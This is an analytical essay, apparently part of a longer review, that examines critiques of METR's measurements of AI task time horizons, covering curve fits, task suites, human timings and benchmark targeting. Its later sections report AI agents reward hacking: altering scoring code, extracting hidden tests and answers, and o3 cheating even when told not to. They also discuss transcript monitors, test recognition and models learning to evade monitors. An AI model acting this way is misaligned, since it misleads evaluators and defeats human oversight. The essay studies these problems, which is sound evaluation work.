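The difference between the two doubling times is largely geometric. On a chart of log-odds of success against the logarithm of task length, the model and the people each have a downward-sloping line, and the new horizon is where the lines cross. As a model improves, its line moves up, and the point where it crosses a horizontal line, such as 50%, moves to the right. The point where it crosses the sloping human line moves faster. If the human line is 72% as steep as the model's, that point moves 3.6 times as fast, which matches the ratio between the doubling times.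 If the two lines became parallel, the horizon would be infinite or undefined. The new horizon is a poor basis for extrapolation because it is so sensitive to small changes in slope, and it is also affected by every human failure that had nothing to do with task difficulty.

### Whether every doubling is worth the same

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. In the same METR note, Kwa accepted that a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, would be better, and gave the wish for a simple method as one reason for not having used it. Barry fitted a separate spline to each model and gained nothing in accuracy. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, fitted a single spline to all the models at once, using 228 tasks and 26 AIs:

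log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here α is an AI's ability, and β is the same for all AIs. The function f converts human time into difficulty for an AI. If f is a straight line, this is the logistic curve Barry had tried, with one slope for all models. METR also assumed a straight line for its published horizons, but used a separate slope for each model.

Their more elaborate version draws on item-response theory, which examiners use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. The model gives each task its own difficulty, starting from the value that f predicts for the task's length and adjusting it for the task's family and for how AIs performed on it. It also accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts to succeed or fail together.

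Nguyen and Fithian tested both versions on task families they had left out of the fitting. Both versions scored better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 of their measures. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and some of these AIs' new estimates fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. For most individual AIs the improvement was too small to be sure of, and for the strongest AIs the three methods give nearly the same curve.

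The spline is close to a straight line except between two and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for an AI, whatever their length. An AI whose horizon goes from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to five hours, though both horizons have grown tenfold.

Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of task length normally adds 0.6 log-odds of difficulty, but only a fifth of that in the flat stretch. A tenfold gain in time horizon is 3.3 doublings. Above 30 minutes, that gain requires ability to rise by 2.0, which would raise the AI's success rate on a given task from 50% to 88%. In the flat stretch, ability needs to rise by only 0.4, enough to raise the success rate on the same task from 50% to 60%.

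This finding is a reason to discount some of the apparent progress of 2023 and 2024, when the best models were passing through that range. It only slightly weakens forecasts based on the later trend, because the curve is nearly straight from under an hour to many hours, the range the best models have covered since. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth itself.

One of their results favours METR's chart. When they plotted the ability scores alone, with the scale stretched to match, the points almost coincided with METR's horizons (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's straight-line assumption seems to average out the bend, so its chart tracks ability better than it tracks minutes. Steady exponential growth in the horizon corresponds to steady growth in ability. With a doubling time of 4.3 months and an average slope, ability rises by about 1.7 in log-odds a year,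 enough to raise the success rate on a task from 50% to 84%.

This steady rise may not mean steady progress. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, argues that benchmark results may show only which of two models is better, not by how much. Equal steps in ability on the log-odds scale need not have equal practical value. Human time has the main advantage of being easier to interpret, but equal steps in time can differ in difficulty, as the flat stretch shows. A forecast needs the horizon to predict how much work AI can take over, which METR's pass-and-fail records don't measure.

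### Different futures from the same past

Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated task difficulty, model ability and the path of ability over time together, whereas most reanalyses estimate the horizons first and then fit a trend line to them. Moss used a Bayesian method, which starts from stated assumptions about the unknown quantities and updates them on the data. Assuming exponential growth, Moss obtained a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1, close to METR's result on TH1.1.

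Moss then tried three other growth curves in place of the exponential, and all four fitted the TH1.1 results about equally well. The table shows when the 50% horizon would reach 125 years under each curve, a length that some forecasters associate with fully automated programming.

| Shape of growth | Mean date for a 125-year horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
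| Accelerating (quadratic) | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law, which can speed up or slow down | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| S-curve with a ceiling | almost never | almost never reaches even one month |

Kwa replied that METR has results going back to GPT-2 in 2019 and guessed that an exponential, or a curve slightly faster than one, would fit the whole series best. Moss added the older models and found that the four shapes still fitted about equally well, although a single smooth curve fitted poorly around a visible bend before Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fitted power law grew faster than an exponential, so there was no sign of a gradual power-law slowdown. But the data could not rule out a ceiling just above the horizons measured so far. Choosing between these futures requires evidence from outside the data, such as how long developers can keep adding computing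 power.

Moss's other claim, that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, has not held up as well. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so an 80% success rate could refer to a task of average difficulty for its length or to one picked at random. The horizon is much shorter for a random task, because hard tasks lower the success rate more than easy ones raise it. METR had published an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Moss calculated 21 minutes for an average task and 48 seconds for a random one, and argued that METR had reported roughly the horizon for an average task.

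Kwa and Barry replied in the comments that METR's curve already comes closer to describing a random task, since METR fits it to every attempt on every task of a given length, easy or hard. Moss acknowledged describing METR's method incorrectly. Barry also suggested that the 48-second figure might be too low. Many task lengths are estimates, and Moss's model treats errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty, which makes the tasks look more varied than they are. Barry's own Bayesian model, which calculates the horizon for tasks that people had actually completed, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. Even on Moss's figures, the change would delay the forecasts by only 10 to 20 months.

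### Errors that grow with task length

Refitting METR's results can show how much the trend depends on the shape of the curve, on particular tasks and on random errors in the human completion times. It cannot detect an error that changes steadily with task length, because such an error looks the same in the data as faster or slower progress.

Suppose METR's times are right for four-minute tasks but twice the true value for 16-hour tasks, with the error growing smoothly in between. The measured growth from four minutes to 16 hours is 7.9 doublings, but the real growth would be 6.9, so the true doubling time would be 14% longer than the measured one. For the true doubling time to be twice the measured one, the times for 16-hour tasks would have to be about 15 times too high, which is hard to believe of tasks that skilled people have attempted.

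The recent trend is more sensitive to error. Going from one hour to 16 hours takes only four doublings, so an error that grows twofold over that range makes the doubling time a third longer, and one that grows fourfold doubles it. Human timings also become scarce in this range.

The error could make AI progress look either slower or faster than it is. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility, which cannot be tested with the available data, that METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. Their times would then understate how long an ordinary professional needs for long tasks, and AI would be improving faster than the chart shows. Progress would be slower than shown if the estimates become more inflated as tasks get longer. Settling this would require knowing who attempted which task, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for that data.

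The relation between human time and difficulty could also change on tasks longer than any analysed so far. Nguyen and Fithian's curve ends at 30 hours, and they warn that it could become flat or steep again beyond that, which a straight-line fit would not reveal. If difficulty barely rose between a week and a month of work, a small improvement in a model's ability could raise its horizon from a week to a month. If difficulty rose steeply, progress would seem to stall. TH2 extends into this range, but mostly with estimated human times, so errors in the estimates could easily look like a bend in the curve.

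## What the tasks are and how people were timed on them

Anyone who refits METR's curves still relies on the tasks METR chose and the human times it recorded for them. Nguyen and Fithian list five conditions that a time horizon must meet to be a valid measure of ability, but they tested only whether human time predicts an AI's success and whether equal steps in time mean the same thing along the whole scale. They assumed the other three, which are that the tasks represent real work, that one number can capture a task's difficulty and another an AI's ability, and that human time has a clear meaning and METR measured it well. Most of METR's critics dispute the first or last of these three assumptions.

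### What the suites contain

The original suite combined three collections of tasks.

| Collection | Tasks | Human time | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (short software tasks) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Do simple arithmetic; complete one word of code; pick the file name most likely to contain a password |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Look up a fact on Wikipedia; set up a web server at a given address; write a program for a graphics chip |
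| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Train GPT-2 to act as a chatbot; speed up a calculation on a graphics chip |

The SWAA tasks mainly extend the trend back to GPT-2. Kwa conceded in a METR note that they are of lower quality than some existing easy benchmarks, but thought this hardly mattered because the trend's slope is much the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

Forecasts depend mostly on HCAST, which also supplied all 73 of the tasks METR added in TH1.1. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 found that most HCAST tasks between about one and a half and three and a half hours long, around the lengths that mattered in 2025, were either machine-learning engineering or "capture the flag" contests. In these contests, a competitor breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

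Because the tasks cover so few subjects, a weakness in one of them can determine a model's horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long but none of the six between two and four hours, most of which were hacking contests. On METR's curve, its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. shash42 suspected that, for safety reasons, Anthropic had held back from training the model to hack. If so, the measured horizon partly reflected Anthropic's policy on hacking. Kwa put the small number and narrow range of tasks near the top of a list of reasons people overrate the chart.

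### What the selection rules leave out

*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* (2025) points out that the HCAST tasks can be scored automatically, need only text, can be done from a command line and require much less background knowledge than ordinary software work. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph* (2026), quotes further differences that METR itself had listed. No task involves working with or against anyone else. Few tasks limit a resource such as money or computing time, few penalize a single mistake, and the environment usually stays the same unless the agent changes it.

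These rules exclude tasks such as deciding what a product should do, negotiating a deadline with another team, or repairing a system that only three colleagues understand. METR had practical reasons for the rules, because automatic scoring makes it cheap to run each agent many times, and avoiding tasks where a single mistake means failure lowers the cost of timing people.

Nguyen and Fithian define a model's 50% horizon as the task length at which it completes half of the tasks drawn from some population. In these terms, the representativeness objection is that METR's trend estimates progress on the population its tasks come from, whereas a forecast of automation needs an estimate of progress on valuable work, which is a different population.

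Suppose that 40% of valuable tasks of a certain length resemble METR's, and that a model completes half of those but only a tenth of the rest. Its success rate on all valuable work of that length is 26%, so its horizon on valuable work is shorter than the one METR measures. METR could not detect this gap between the two horizons by running more trials on its own tasks. It also could not tell whether the gap was closing, because that depends on how fast the success rate rises on tasks outside the suite.

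METR's own population of tasks is hard to define. When it released TH1.1, METR acknowledged that it had updated the suite without rigid selection criteria. The new tasks came from HCAST and had passed METR's quality checks since the first paper. METR also removed 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or an agent could easily cheat. These repairs are sensible, but they don't make the suite a sample of any particular kind of work.

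Kwa describes another filter. Like most people who write benchmarks, METR's researchers mostly write tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within one or two years. Benchmarks need such tasks because a test that no model can pass does not help to compare models. But METR then has little reason to include work that nobody expects agents to manage soon, and if that work is left out, slow progress on it cannot slow the measured trend.

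METR partly answers the problem of context by saying that its tasks need little of it, so newcomers are at less of a disadvantage. *Two red-team critiques* objects that this makes the comparison fair but irrelevant to automation, because programmers usually know the code they work on. It proposes adding realistic context to the tasks and timing people who already have that context. That would better test whether an agent could take over someone's job, though METR would have to find several people who know each codebase well.

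### How a score becomes a number of hours

shash42 also showed that the exponential trend appears even without knowing which tasks each model passed. The overall percentage of passes is enough, together with the lengths of the tasks and a fixed slope for the curve.

Small differences in score can correspond to large differences in horizon because the task lengths vary so widely. The tasks take from one second to 30 hours, a range of 16.7 doublings. If they were evenly spaced, and a model passed everything up to some length and nothing beyond it, each extra percentage point would add a sixth of a doubling to its horizon. A reader commenting on shash42's post gives overall scores of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. Under these assumptions, the nine points between o3 and Opus 4.5 would multiply the horizon by 2.8. METR's original figures for the two models, 94 and 289 minutes,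 differ by a factor of 3.1.

The same reader said that a chart of the raw scores would support the opposite story, in which a year of rapidly growing investment raised scores by about ten percentage points. The reader also doubted that Opus 4.5 was three times as capable as o3. This is close to Gregory Lewis's objection that equal steps on a benchmark need not be equal steps in ability.

One of the METR paper's authors replied that people should not expect a model with twice the horizon to feel twice as good, and guessed that doubling the horizon might speed up work on tasks much longer than the horizon by only about 1.2 times. This is a reasonable defence of the measure, but it also means that useful output can rise much more slowly than horizons do.

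Converting scores to hours makes the result less dependent on how many easy and hard tasks METR happens to include. If METR added 100 easy tasks, every model's percentage score would rise, but its horizon would stay roughly the same, because the curve takes the length of each task into account. The horizon does, however, depend heavily on the human times.

### The people METR timed

METR recruited the people who attempted HCAST mainly through its employees' professional networks. Witkin reports that the recruits typically had more than three years of experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities. The 140 people made 563 attempts, about four each. The 97 HCAST tasks in the original study have 286 successful attempts, about three per task.

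On TH1.1, Nguyen and Fithian count about four attempts per task, including failures. METR sets a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. Successes of two, three and nine hours give a length of three hours and 47 minutes, while their ordinary average is four hours and 40 minutes. For 29% of tasks, METR had no usable times, often because too few people succeeded, so it relied on an expert's estimate.

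Witkin objects mainly to how people were paid. They earned $50 to $100 an hour plus two possible bonuses. Anyone who succeeded at a task received half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time people took on it. The fastest successful person also received their full hourly rate multiplied by that average. Witkin argues that since only one person could win the speed bonus, everyone else made more money by working slowly.

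If a task takes four hours on average, a person paid $80 an hour gets $480 for succeeding in four hours and $560 for succeeding in five. Going slowly therefore pays more for that task but less per hour ($112 instead of $120), because the success bonus is fixed. Someone who could start another task straight away would earn more by finishing quickly. Ho blamed the same incentive to move on for some of the human failures. It's unclear which effect was larger. A fixed payment for each completed task would have removed the incentive to go slowly that Witkin described, but might have strengthened the incentive to move on.

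There is better evidence that the times are too long because people were unfamiliar with the tasks. METR's researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts. On tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across all the recordings, they spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things a specialist might already know. In a separate small test on METR's own code, its engineers were five to 18 times faster than the outside contractors.

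Witkin concludes that the chart cannot be saved. In the comments at Transformer, an AI news site that published a version of the essay, Witkin argues that the chart should not change anyone's mind at all. A reader had objected that it plainly contains some information. Witkin granted that it is decent evidence that AI is getting better at software engineering, but held that it is too noisy to show how much or how fast.

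The small number of people timed per task, three, is a weaker objection than it sounds. If individual times typically differ by a factor of 2.3, the mean of three is uncertain by a factor of about 1.6. That is a large error for one task, but a horizon is estimated from many tasks, so errors largely cancel unless all the times share them. Kwa accepts that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's contractors, but considers consistency more important than the particular skill level METR chose.

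Witkin's best argument is that the errors may grow with task length. A specialist can save little time on a one-minute task but may save a lot on a ten-hour one. If METR had timed specialists, its times for long tasks might have fallen much more than its times for short ones, and the measured horizon would have grown more slowly. But for the long-run doubling time to be twice as long, METR's times for the 16-hour tasks would have to be about 15 times too high. The test on METR's code makes an error that large conceivable for work that relies heavily on local knowledge, but HCAST was designed to avoid such work.

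The time people spent reading instructions has the opposite effect. Suppose it adds five minutes to every task. A task with five minutes of real work then counts as ten minutes, and one with four hours counts as four hours and five minutes. The real work differs by 5.6 doublings, but the recorded times differ by only 4.6. Correcting for reading time would therefore make AI progress look faster. Reading time may also help explain why Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AIs, since some may take people longer only because the instructions are longer.

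Witkin is right that METR's confidence intervals leave out errors in the human times, but a later reanalysis that included those errors changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The recorded times also predict fairly well which tasks models fail, which they could not do if they were mostly noise, so the evidence justifies some update. The times give a usable ranking of tasks by length and a rough estimate of the growth rate, but they are a poor guide to how long a competent employee would take.

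### Comparing models with human success rates

The human-relative horizon is the length of the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as the people METR timed, so it seems to avoid the need for an arbitrary threshold. It doubled every 1.9 months. GPT-5's human-relative horizon was about 4.5 hours, roughly twice its 50% horizon at the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, the same calculation gave 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years.

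That length is where the model's line of log-odds crosses the people's:

log₂ t = (a − aₕ) / (b − bₕ)

Here a is the model's log-odds on a one-minute task and b is how much they drop each time the task length doubles, while aₕ and bₕ are the same values for people. When b and bₕ are almost equal, the denominator is close to zero and the horizon becomes very large.

Suppose a model's log-odds of success on a one-minute task are 0.4 higher than people's. If its log-odds then drop by 0.01 more than theirs with each doubling of task length, the lines cross after 40 doublings, at about a trillion minutes. If they drop by 0.08 more, the lines cross after five doublings, at 32 minutes. A few hundred tasks are too few to distinguish such similar slopes.

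The person who proposed the measure warned against taking the figure for Opus 4.5 literally. When they recalculated it assuming that better-motivated people would succeed about twice as often on METR's longest tasks, the horizon fell from 845,000 years to 36 minutes.

The calculation shows that METR's human success rates cannot serve as a standard of human ability. Extending the trend in those rates to longer tasks implies that METR's participants would complete about 3% of month-long tasks, yet companies routinely give employees projects of that length. Some participants lacked the right expertise or gave up, so their failure rate depends on whom METR recruited and how it paid them, as well as on how hard the tasks were. METR's usual horizons are less affected because they use only the times of people who succeeded, though those times come from the same participants under the same pay scheme.

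### Whether length measures difficulty

Adam Scholl argues in *The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025) that the time a task takes is not a coherent measure of its difficulty, an objection that better timing would not answer. Claude Shannon needed about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen needed about three to sail the Northwest Passage. Scholl asks whether that makes Amundsen's achievement three fifths as hard. Tasks can be hard because they need physical labour, a huge calculation, another person's agreement or a new idea, and Scholl doubts that hours can serve as a common unit for all of these. It also seems unhelpful to describe what set Isaac Newton apart as a long time horizon.

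A reader replying to shash42 gave the simpler example of a calculator. Multiplying two numbers by hand takes a person longer the more digits they have, but a calculator gets every product right until the result no longer fits in its memory. One could calculate its time horizon for multiplication, but could not use that figure to predict how it would do on other tasks of the same length. Human time is a good guide to difficulty for a machine only if roughly the same things are hard for both machines and people.

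Within METR's suite, the time a task takes humans evidently predicts its difficulty for models to some extent. Readers of shash42's post compared the models' average success rate on each task with the logarithm of human time. Across all the tasks, length accounted for 83% of the variation in success. Without the SWAA tasks, the figure fell to 51%, although the slope of the line hardly changed. A METR researcher replied that some fall is inevitable when the range of lengths shrinks. If every task took 47 minutes, length could explain none of the variation, however well it predicted difficulty in general. That is correct, but forecasters care about tasks longer than a minute, and for those tasks length leaves about half of the variation in success unexplained.

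Defenders of the measure reply to Scholl that a trend can be useful without a theory behind it. They compare time horizons to scaling laws, the regular improvement in a language model's predictions as developers add data and computing power. Better predictions brought many other abilities, though nobody had derived this from first principles. Scholl accepts that a crude measure can predict well, but he sees more evidence for scaling laws than for horizons, and thinks that even scaling laws are of little use for predicting when transformative AI will arrive.

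Hours, on a logarithmic scale, might also be a natural unit. One of the METR paper's authors suggests thinking of a complex task as several simpler ones joined together, as a shopping trip consists of driving to the shop, buying the food and driving back. If each step up in complexity combines three tasks from the level below, each step triples the time, so the steps are equally spaced on a logarithmic scale. This describes a large programming project better than it describes Shannon's five years, which nobody could have divided into known parts in advance.

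Scholl's objection is therefore strongest when a forecaster extends the trend from software to work that is hard for other reasons. Even if the trend is accurate for programming, it may not show when AI will make discoveries or run organisations.

Scholl's second argument is that tasks a program can check are likely to be easier on average. To write such a check, someone has to know in advance what would count as a solution, and a solution that people can already specify tends to be closer to what they already know. Scholl acknowledges that famous open problems in mathematics are exceptions, since a conjecture can be precise and still extremely hard to prove. Scholl also shares Ord's concern that developers can easily train models on checkable tasks, so a benchmark made of them may overstate ability on other kinds of tasks even if its own tasks are difficult.

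### How METR built TH2

For TH2, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in their title that the capabilities they track are becoming harder to measure. Most of TH2's human times are estimates.

METR had relied increasingly on estimated times for long tasks before then. It had timed people on six of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in TH1, but on only five of the 31 in TH1.1. It also revised the human times of 26 existing tasks between the two suites. Cotra described the times for long tasks as often "guesstimated" and gave this as one reason not to take Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon literally.

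Cost is an obstacle to timing people on week-long tasks. At $100 an hour, each attempt at a 40-hour task costs $4,000 before bonuses. If people succeeded about a fifth of the time, roughly their rate on METR's 12-hour tasks, METR would need about 15 attempts to get three successful times, which would cost $60,000 per task. Thirty such tasks would cost $1.8 million.

If the errors in the time estimates are independent and as large as METR expects, mostly within a factor of four, they would typically make the average length of 25 long tasks wrong by only about a quarter. An error shared across the estimates is more worrying, because adding more tasks with estimated times will not reduce it. For example, if the researchers tend to judge a three-day task to be a week's work, the horizons of all the strongest models will be too long. According to Kwa, Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, pointed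 out that such an error could already have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025, when few of the longest tasks had measured times.

The finding that the best models can complete about a working week of human labour therefore depends largely on how long METR's researchers think the tasks would take people. Their estimates may well be right, since they know the tasks and have timed people on many shorter ones. METR could check the estimates by timing people on a random sample of the new tasks. Ten tasks would be enough to reveal a large error common to the estimates, and would cost about $600,000 on the figures above.

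## Whether cheating and benchmark targeting inflate the measured horizons

In METR's curves, every recorded pass counts as a real success. A pass can overstate what a model would do at work if the agent cheated, if its developer had trained it heavily on similar tasks, or if it behaved differently because it recognised a test. Any of these could inflate the current horizon, but they would exaggerate its growth rate only if the effect were larger for newer models than for older ones.

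### Cheating and how METR finds it

Reward hacking means obtaining a passing score without doing what the task intended. Agents in METR's tests have altered scoring code, looked up the reference answer used to check their work, and prevented the scorer from timing their programs properly. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), an early version of o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of its HCAST runs. On RE-Bench it did so in about 30% of runs, more than 43 times the HCAST rate, and on one problem it cheated in every run. The rate may be higher on RE-Bench because its tasks let the model read the whole scoring function.

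On some tasks o3 seems to have misunderstood what was allowed, but on many it did not. When METR asked o3 whether one of its plans respected the user's intention, it answered no all ten times. METR also added an instruction not to cheat to one task, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. People almost never cheated in these ways. METR knew of one case, even though it paid people more for better scores. The human times therefore mostly measure honest work, and comparing agents with humans is fair only if the agents' passes also come from honest work.

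In 2025 METR excluded successful cheating from its reported results, and its standard method now counts cheating as a failure. This only works if the cheating is detected. On RE-Bench, METR's staff inspected unusually high scores. HCAST scores are capped at 1, so cheating there doesn't produce unusually high scores. Instead, a second model read the transcripts and flagged suspicious runs for people to review.

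METR compared the two methods, having a model read transcripts and checking high scores, on RE-Bench runs by an older Claude model. The transcript reader found four cases of cheating and the score check found three, including two that both found. If the methods miss cases independently, there were about six cases in all. That is too few to give a reliable detection rate, but the result supports METR's warning that its counts may be much too low. METR now also searches transcripts for keywords, and several people check the flagged runs before it finalises the scores.

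### How much undetected cheating would matter

Suppose an agent solves a task honestly with probability p and, when it would otherwise fail, gets away with cheating a fraction u of the time. Its measured success rate is p + (1 − p)u. Where that rate is 50%, the odds of an honest success are 1 − 2u, so the measured horizon is too long by

−ln(1 − 2u) / b doublings,

where b is again the drop in log-odds each time the task length doubles. With the average b of 0.6, undetected cheating in 10% of would-be failures adds 0.4 doublings, and in 20% it adds 0.9. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, those errors would make a forecast about one month and three months too early. This calculation considers only tasks near the horizon, whereas METR fits its curve to all tasks at once, so the true error could be larger or smaller.

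Distorting the slope would take much more cheating. For cheating to account for half of the recent growth, the share of would-be failures that count as successes because METR missed the cheating would have to rise from zero to 32% within a year, and to 43% after two years.

### Two horizons for the same model

For two OpenAI models, METR calculated the horizon both with cheating counted as failure and with cheating counted as success.

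| Model | Cheating counts as failure | Cheating counts as success | Difference in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | about 13 hours | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | over 270 hours | at least 4.6 |

The GPT-5.4 figures come from a news report by Smith on METR's preliminary results, and the GPT-5.6 Sol figures come from the evaluation METR (2026) published in June. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model sometimes found ways to reveal a task's hidden tests, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

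When METR also discarded the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, it got a horizon of 71 hours. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 13 to 11,400 hours, because discarding those runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three horizon estimates a robust measurement.

The 270-hour figure is the least informative about ability because it counts work the model did not do. Discarding the cheating runs is probably also too generous. If a model cheats mostly when it can't find an honest solution, the remaining runs will be on tasks it finds easier. Counting cheating as failure is too strict, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. So if METR caught most of the cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol's true horizon was probably somewhat longer than 11.3 hours.

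METR concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to judge a single model when the measurement fails, but a forecaster can't use the resulting judgement as independent evidence that the trend continued.

Under the standard rule, GPT-5.6 Sol did not set a record. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places it about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The doubling time describes growth in the longest horizons at each date, so the cheating that METR detected in GPT-5.6 Sol did not steepen the trend. The trend would have been far steeper if the cheating had been counted as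 success.

### Whether newer models cheat more

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, looked for cheating in 475 runs by each of five models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, though the differences between these three could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

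GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated about equally often in the Institute's tests, yet changing the scoring rule shifted their METR horizons by very different amounts. The Institute and METR used different tasks and agent software, so the comparison is loose. But it suggests that a model's overall cheating rate is a poor guide to the error in its horizon, which depends heavily on whether the model cheats on the few longest tasks.

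More recent tests show less cheating by the leading models. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports independent tests by the safety company Gray Swan, which ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. The reward-hacking rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each had a rate of 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

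If undetected cheating had been driving the trend, growth should have faltered as the leading models began to cheat less. Instead, METR's November results put the best models at about a working week. This is indirect evidence against the objection, because no one has published paired horizons for the newest models. Those models may also cheat in ways that are harder to spot. In its 2025 post, METR warned that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating can teach the model to evade the monitor.

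A fall in cheating can make progress look faster. If an older model cheats on a task it could have solved and METR marks the run as a failure, a newer model with the same ability will score higher by solving the task honestly. This could explain some of the gain from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, though the effect on the frontier trend would be smaller because GPT-5.6 Sol was not at the frontier.

### Training on tasks like METR's

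A developer can also lengthen a model's horizon by training it on the kinds of task the suite contains. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the subjects of METR's tasks are public, so a company could collect machine-learning and cybersecurity problems to train on. A company could do this without having METR in mind, because developers have commercial reasons to improve at such work. The post argues that METR's chart therefore measures exactly what developers are concentrating on.

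In a note for METR, Kwa accepts much of this, since developers already train their models extensively on tasks that a program can score. Kwa considers it hard to write automatically scored tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance at all, because METR would have to make them more realistic than the developers' own training tasks.

Unlike cheating, such training makes a model better at the tasks. It misleads forecasters only to the extent that the improvement doesn't carry over to other work. Training a model to debug thousands of programs may well make it better at debugging customers' programs, which is real progress toward automating software work, but it may not make the model any better at deciding which program to write.

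METR's private tasks can be used to test for the crudest form of targeting, training on the test questions themselves. When METR runs those tasks on open-source models, it uses only providers that don't retain the data. Barry's check found that most models do nearly as well when the public tasks are excluded. Opus 4.6 is the exception, but its strength on the RE-Bench problems could come from training on similar problems or from a broader skill.

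The tasks that METR added in January 2026 provide a second test. If developers had fitted their models to the particular tasks in the old suite, adding new tasks should have lowered the models' horizons. GPT-5's horizon rose instead, and METR (2026) found that the new estimates for the 14 models it re-evaluated generally fell within the old confidence intervals. But neither test shows much about whether developers trained their models on the same kinds of task, because the private and added tasks cover the same subjects as the other tasks.

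Testing whether benchmark targeting inflates the measured horizons requires benchmarks that developers are less likely to have targeted. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for recent accelerations in several measures of capability and found them in three. These were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically and developers have openly tried to improve. Epoch found no comparable acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models must solve without external tools, a set-up that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

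This is what we would expect if the targeting argument were right, but one benchmark is weak evidence. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models arrived, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. That baseline is so short that Epoch AI could easily have missed a real acceleration.

Results on METR's own judgment tasks also favour the targeting argument. Models designed evaluations that METR's staff found useless, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports. These results come from one date, so they cannot show whether the gap in ability is growing, and the tasks may be harder for models for reasons other than a lack of similar training.

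Targeting affects the slope only if its contribution keeps increasing. Suppose it explains the whole change from a seven-month doubling time to one of 3.6 months. Horizons on untargeted work would then double 1.7 times a year while METR's measured horizons doubled 3.3 times, and the ratio between them would triple every year. That gap should become visible within a year or two if METR repeats the same judgment tasks and finds a way to express the results in human time. Until then, forecasters can only infer targeting's contribution to the slope from what developers train on.

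Even in this case, the forecast would be delayed rather than refuted. If horizons on untargeted work were already a working week long, the best models would need about 14 months instead of seven to reach a working month. If those horizons were shorter, the delay would be greater. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth before 2024 at about threefold a year, close to the original doubling time, so exponential growth predates the recent expansion of reinforcement learning.

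### Recognising a test

A model that recognises a test could try harder than usual, look for the scorer, or deliberately do badly. Trying harder would lengthen the measured horizon relative to the model's ordinary performance, and doing badly would shorten it. Recognition would distort the slope of the trend only if it became more common or changed behaviour more strongly from one model to the next.

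During METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, the model's written reasoning on one task named METR as the probable evaluator. METR (2025) reviewed GPT-5's reasoning and found many cases of cheating, but judged it unlikely that the model was strategically underperforming. Separate METR experiments support this use of written reasoning. When a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the text that it was using the clue. Such reviews might still miss a model that could recognise a test and hold back without writing anything down.

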